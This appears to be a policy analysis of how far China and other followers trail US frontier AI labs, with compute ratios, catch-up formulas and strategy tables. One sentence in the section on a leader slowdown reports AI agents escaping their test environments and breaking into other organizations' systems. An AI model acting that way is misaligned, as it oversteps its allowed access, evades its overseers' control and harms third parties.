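All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not exactly China with the United States. The difference is small, because the best open models are mostly Chinese, and in April 2026 the open Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang compares the two countries directly and puts the American lead at six to nine months. A range of three to nine months is reasonable for released models, but the true lag is longer because the measurements leave out models that the leaders have built but not released.

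### Multiples behind

The gap in inputs is usually expressed as a ratio. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, calculated how much heat these could remove, and concluded that the four buildings likely to hold AI chips could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They then used Huawei's sales records to estimate which chips were available when each building opened.

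Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger today.

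Estimates of chip production differ more. The Hudson Institute cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that put 2026 production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The ratio of US to Huawei production is then between 43 and 111, while Epoch AI estimates a ratio of about 25 for Nvidia to Huawei.

China has access to more compute than it produces. Blablová and Rahman note that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The Russian site ServerNews reported in October that Chinese companies also have access this year to foreign cloud computing worth about a million H100s, which is more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. This is why comparisons of total capacity give lower ratios than comparisons of chip production. Wang puts the American advantage in total capacity at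 about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's advantage over its Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to one.

The table converts each ratio into years, using the present growth rate of 2.5 times a year in the computing power of chips sold.

| Comparison | Leader's multiple | Years of growth |
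|---|---|---|
| Leading American laboratory and Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| United States and China, total compute | 7–9 | 2.1–2.4 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 | 3.5 |
| American and Huawei's output in 2026, Institute for Progress | 43–111 | 4.1–5.1 |

Even the smallest ratio equals more than a year of growth, so China is further behind in compute than in models.

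### Why models trail by less than chips

American companies divide their country's compute among many competing projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives this as the reason a fivefold national advantage in compute might leave China only three to six months behind. By its figures, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. The companies also use much of their compute to serve customers.

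Extra compute also speeds up research less than proportionally, because some steps must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

That still can't explain a stable lag. A Chinese laboratory working independently at 1/1.9 of the leader's speed would achieve in a year what the leader achieves in 6.3 months, so it would fall another 5.7 months behind every year. But by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by less than DeepSeek-R1 did nearly two years earlier. Chinese developers are probably getting much of their progress from the leaders, through published research, experienced staff and distillation.

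Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, 173 days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many. Better training methods alone could explain this difference only if they cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 170 a year, which is implausible. Some of the difference may be an error, since Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but copying what already worked is a likely cause of the rest.

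A follower also needs only enough chips for one large training run, not as many as the leader has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls this "critical mass" and compares it to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require equal numbers of weapons. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second. At Horinger, for example, chips equal to 81,000 H100s running at a quarter of their top speed for 90 days would complete 1.6 × 10^26 calculations, more than twice the estimate for GPT-5. This assumes that Huawei's chips could finish such a run, but DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them and did not succeed.

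A developer can therefore stay a few months behind with a fraction of the leader's compute. To overtake the leader, it would have to find out for itself what works, and its compute relative to the leader's would then matter much more.

### When would compute be equal?

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, the follower's compute grows at a continuous rate *a*, and the leader's grows at a continuous rate *b*. After *t* years, the leader's advantage is *R* × e^((*b* − *a*)*t*). The two are equal when this expression is 1, which happens after

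*T* = ln(*R*)/(*a* − *b*) years.

A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If the follower's compute grows fivefold a year and the leader's threefold, *a* = ln 5 = 1.609 and *b* = ln 3 = 1.099. A 25-fold gap then closes in *T* = ln 25/(*a* − *b*) = 3.219/0.511, or about 6.3 years.

| Follower's growth per year | Leader grows 2.5 times | Leader grows 3 times | Leader grows 4 times |
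|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 17.7 years | Never | Never |
| 4 times | 6.8 years | 11.2 years | Never |
| 5 times | 4.6 years | 6.3 years | 14.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.3 years | 2.7 years | 3.5 years |

If the follower's growth rate *a* equals the leader's growth rate *b*, the ratio between them stays the same, and if *a* is smaller, the gap widens. Even a follower growing 200 percent a year will never catch a leader growing at the same rate.

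The starting ratio has much less effect than the growth rates, because the formula uses its logarithm. If the follower's compute grows fivefold a year and the leader's threefold, raising the ratio from 25 to 111 would lengthen the wait from 6.3 to 9.2 years. With the ratio still at 25, slowing the follower's growth to fourfold would lengthen the wait to 11.2 years. A gift that doubled the follower's compute once would shorten the wait by 1.4 years. A government that wants to catch up should therefore care more about the growth rate than about the size of any single purchase.

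The formula gives the date when the follower's yearly output equals the leader's, but the leader would still have more chips from earlier years. In the fivefold and threefold example, the follower would need about nine more months to match the leader's stock.

China's actual growth is far below fivefold. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's production is less than doubling, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to about 1.5 million in 2026. ServerNews reported a forecast that foreign compute available to Chinese users would grow 2.8-fold by the end of 2027. If China's total compute grew 2.8-fold each year and America's grew 2.5-fold, a ninefold gap would take 19 years to close. The forecast came a month before the United States restricted Chinese users' rentals of foreign compute.

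The result is similar with Epoch AI's forecast for chips with Chinese memory, in which Nvidia's advantage over Huawei falls from about 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. The gap halves in two years, so *a* − *b* is ln 2/2, or about 0.35. At that pace, Huawei's output would match Nvidia's in about 2041.

No growth rate in this range could last that long. After 6.3 years of fivefold annual growth, Huawei's yearly output would be about 25,000 times today's level, equivalent to roughly 22 billion H100s. Electricity and money would run out well before then. Growth will have to slow for both leader and follower, and the follower gains most if the leader reaches these limits first. China may have an advantage in electricity, since it uses about twice as much as the United States and plans large projects centrally, as ARI notes.

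For models, the same formula gives a much more encouraging result. Mozilla estimates that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as those open models handle. This task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, which gives *T* = ln 1.74/(2.13 − 1.51), or about 11 months. Other evidence doesn't support such rapid convergence. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has grown by a month, and open models can improve faster than closed ones only while there is something left to copy.

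### The case for a quick catch-up

Someone who believes that policy can close the gap within a few years has to accept four premises:

1. The policy adds to the input that the lagging actor is short of.
2. The addition arrives before the frontier has moved out of reach.
3. The leaders neither block the policy nor strengthen their own position in the same way.
4. Arriving late is still worth a lot.

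China's fastest measures add people and data, but it is short of compute. Better researchers and data make each chip more productive, as Kimi K2.5 suggests, though the leaders can use most of the same improvements. If a new method halves the compute both sides need for a given result, the ratio between them stays the same, and only the savings from copying are exclusive to the follower.

Slow measures do affect the supply of compute, but a fab approved today will open when the market is much larger. The CSIS argument about critical mass is a good reply for the near future, because a follower can train one competitive model without matching the leader's growth. But the compute needed for such a model is rising too, and CSIS expects a frontier training run to require millions of chips by 2030 if present trends continue. China could probably keep training models close to the frontier in 2027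 with the chips it has, but this will become harder every year.

The leaders will probably also try to slow a lagging actor down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November 2026 the American government and laboratories moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. He suggests that this could extend the American lead from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. Such forecasts are uncertain because developers can find ways around each restriction. The United States is also weakening its own position with visa fees and refusals. Still, a plan for China to catch up is unrealistic if it assumes no interference. That assumption is more reasonable for American companies and, to a lesser extent, for allied countries.

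The value of catching up late depends on what the AI is used for. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that there is limited time to set the terms of competition between democracies and China. Anthropic would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, but its argument is strong if a small lead in AI makes the next lead larger. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A hospital or factory loses little by using a model six months old. JPMorganChase similarly warns that too much attention to fast-moving developments can lead decision-makers to overlook slower ones. In cyber conflict, however, a few months can be decisive, because an attacker can exploit a flaw before the other side has a model good enough to find it.

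The four premises are therefore most plausible together when the aim is to use AI widely, and least plausible when it is for China to overtake the leading American laboratories.

### People, chips or data first

A lagging actor with limited money and political attention might concentrate on one input. The table gives the likely results of each choice, starting at the end of 2026.

| Strategy | After one year | After three years | After seven years |
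|---|---|---|---|
| People first | Experienced recruits have produced an improved model | Recruits pursue their own ideas, if they have enough chips | The first new doctoral students have graduated |
| Chips first | Imported or rented chips are running | New data centers are open, but a new fab is not | A fab is at or near full volume |
| Data first | Synthetic data and distillation have improved existing models | Further gains depend on compute and new verifiers | Slow public datasets, such as health records, are available |

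**China** would gain the least from prioritizing talent. ARI cites a projection that it would produce 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. It also had seven million software engineers in 2023, while the United States had four million. Recruitment can still bring home a few exceptional people, and ARI reports signing bonuses of more than $400,000. But Wang notes that Chinese researchers go to the United States partly because they can use more compute there, so more chips might keep more of them at home than higher pay would.

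Over one year, data and imported chips are China's best options. Distillation has become harder, but synthetic data remains cheap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Beijing could start by admitting the 600,000 already waiting in Hong Kong, if Nvidia and Washington still allowed the sales.

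China could also combine the chips it has, which requires no new factory. In AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers about 10 percent of the world's compute, out of its total of 15 percent, in one national project. That would equal or exceed OpenAI's share in the same figures. But the chips are of different types and in different places, and companies would have to take them from paying customers. A national project might produce one very large model, but it would slow other Chinese developers, including some now close to the frontier.

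After three years China should have much more domestic memory, and after seven it may be making 7 nm chips with its own machines. A chips-first strategy is the only one of the three that could eventually make China independent, but it is unlikely to give China equal compute by 2033.

**An allied country without a frontier laboratory** can usually buy the chips that China can't, but has trouble finding somewhere to run them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a large data center takes to go from project approval to first operation.

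| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates for individual countries are uncertain and exclude the initial planning for the land. By these estimates, a German data center approved in December 2026 would open in mid-2030, 18 months after an American one approved the same day. If world additions of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, they would quadruple in those 18 months, so the same chips would make up a much smaller share of them.

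A year after the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building data centers under the European Union's AI Gigafactories program, nobody had started construction on one. The Commission received them in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of the chips.

Money would not solve this quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt data center in the United States costs about $550 million over the center's lifetime, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the center lost typical state tax breaks. They therefore recommend faster permits and grid connections instead of subsidies. Their model relies on public data and many assumptions, but its conclusion fits the experience with fabs,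 where governments have also found it easier to pay for construction than to speed it up.

For such a country, the best first-year strategy is to hire experienced people and rent chips abroad while it builds data centers at home. The new team could start from an open-weight model. If the government does not want to depend on a Chinese one, it could use Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. A country with no laboratory of its own can already get within about six months of the frontier by downloading Ergo.

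Relying on closed American models is riskier. The American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. This is a good reason for an ally to have some compute and expertise of its own, even if it never reaches the frontier. Judging by Rapidus's schedule, a domestic fab would help little before the 2030s.

**A second-tier company** can often act faster than a country because it can hire people and buy compute that already exists. Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers, has far more compute than Moonshot, but Amazon's Ergo trails the frontier by 177 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 93. Amazon may have better models that it hasn't released, but its experience suggests that some companies lack the knowledge to use chips well. Such a company should hire people first. It can bring in researchers from a competitor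 within weeks and expect an improved model in about a year.

A company can have good researchers but too few chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and its total was growing fourfold a year. If a company in SpaceXAI's position grew its compute fivefold a year, it would take 4.7 years to catch up. If it could also double its chips at once, for instance by renting another company's data center, it would take 1.6 years. A single large deal would help such a company much more than it would help China, because the company's starting gap is small and there are enough chips on the market to close a good part of it.

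After three years, a second-tier company's position will depend mostly on the chips and power it has already reserved. Few companies would benefit from building their own chip factory, even over seven years. A data-first strategy helps from the start but is rarely enough on its own, because competitors can generate similar data just as quickly.

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap between open and closed models at 6 to 18 months, and calls it remarkable that laboratories with far smaller budgets have kept the gap stable. These laboratories have shown that they can afford to follow the frontier, but they have not yet overtaken it.

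### If AI speeds up AI research

When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger gap in ability. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubled twice as fast as in Mozilla's estimate, a 4.4-month lag would mean that closed models handle tasks three times as long as open models do, instead of 1.74 times. A Chinese developer could then seem to keep pace when the lag is measured in months, while its models fell further behind in what they can do.

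The leaders may already be speeding up in this way, since METR's estimate for Anthropic implies progress at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI. Parrack explains that this favors the side with more compute, because a laboratory can use extra chips both to run more experiments and to run more AI agents that plan and program them. In the earlier formula for research effort, compute and labor could limit each other. If agents supply the labor, a laboratory with 3.5 times the chips can have 3.5 times as much of both.

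Leaders can also keep their strongest models for themselves. A competitor can't collect answers from a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, so distillation would help less when progress was fastest. A lag that had been stable could then start to grow. If the leader moved 1.9 times as fast as a developer that could no longer learn from it, that developer would fall about 17 months further behind over three years.

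There are several reasons to expect less divergence than this:

- Followers also have AI agents. A model three months behind the frontier can still write most of the code for an experiment.
- Agents need chips to test their ideas, so the leaders' research may speed up much less than the number of agents suggests.
- Ideas spread through papers, products and people who change jobs, even if nobody has access to the model that came up with them.

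Mozilla's finding that open models are improving faster is some evidence that acceleration has not yet widened their gap with the leaders. But the finding covers only released models, and a widening gap would probably appear first between the leaders' internal models and everyone else's. So a government shouldn't take a steady lag in public benchmarks as proof that the gap hasn't widened.

### If the leaders slow down

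After several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower frontier AI development. Parrack examines whether the United States could bear the consequences of a slowdown in which the leading laboratories limited their research but kept running finished models for customers.

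The answer depends on where a follower's progress comes from. Suppose China is six months behind and the leaders' normal speed is 1.

| China's research speed | Leaders continue at normal speed | Leaders work at half speed | Leaders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap stays at 6 months | China catches up in 12 months | China catches up in 6 months |
| 0.53 (1/1.9) | Gap grows by 5.7 months a year | China catches up in about 19 years | China catches up in 11 months |

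China has recently kept pace with the leaders, so its speed might be close to 1. But if it keeps pace mainly by learning from them, it would have less to learn if they slowed down. Its speed would then drop toward what it can achieve alone, and the leaders would lose little of their advantage in a moderate slowdown. In either case, a complete stop would be much more dangerous for them.

Parrack calculates the same trade-off in terms of compute. A laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese competitor could match its research speed using less than a third of its own chips, and use the rest for safety work or customers. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. If China put half its compute into research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much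 compute left as China for running models.

Working more slowly may also cause less delay than it seems, because the leaders don't progress at full speed now. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks.

If China stole the weights of a leading model, it would erase most of the American lead overnight, however fast the two sides had chosen to move. Parrack argues that a slowdown would give American laboratories time to improve their security, but this would help only if they used the time that way. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate.

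Second-tier companies could catch up more quickly than China. If a slowdown applied only to the largest laboratories, Amazon could keep buying chips, hiring their researchers and learning from their published work. If the leaders moved at half speed and such a company kept its pace, it would close a six-month gap in a year. A rule meant to slow frontier development while preserving the American lead would therefore have to cover companies approaching the frontier as well as those already there.
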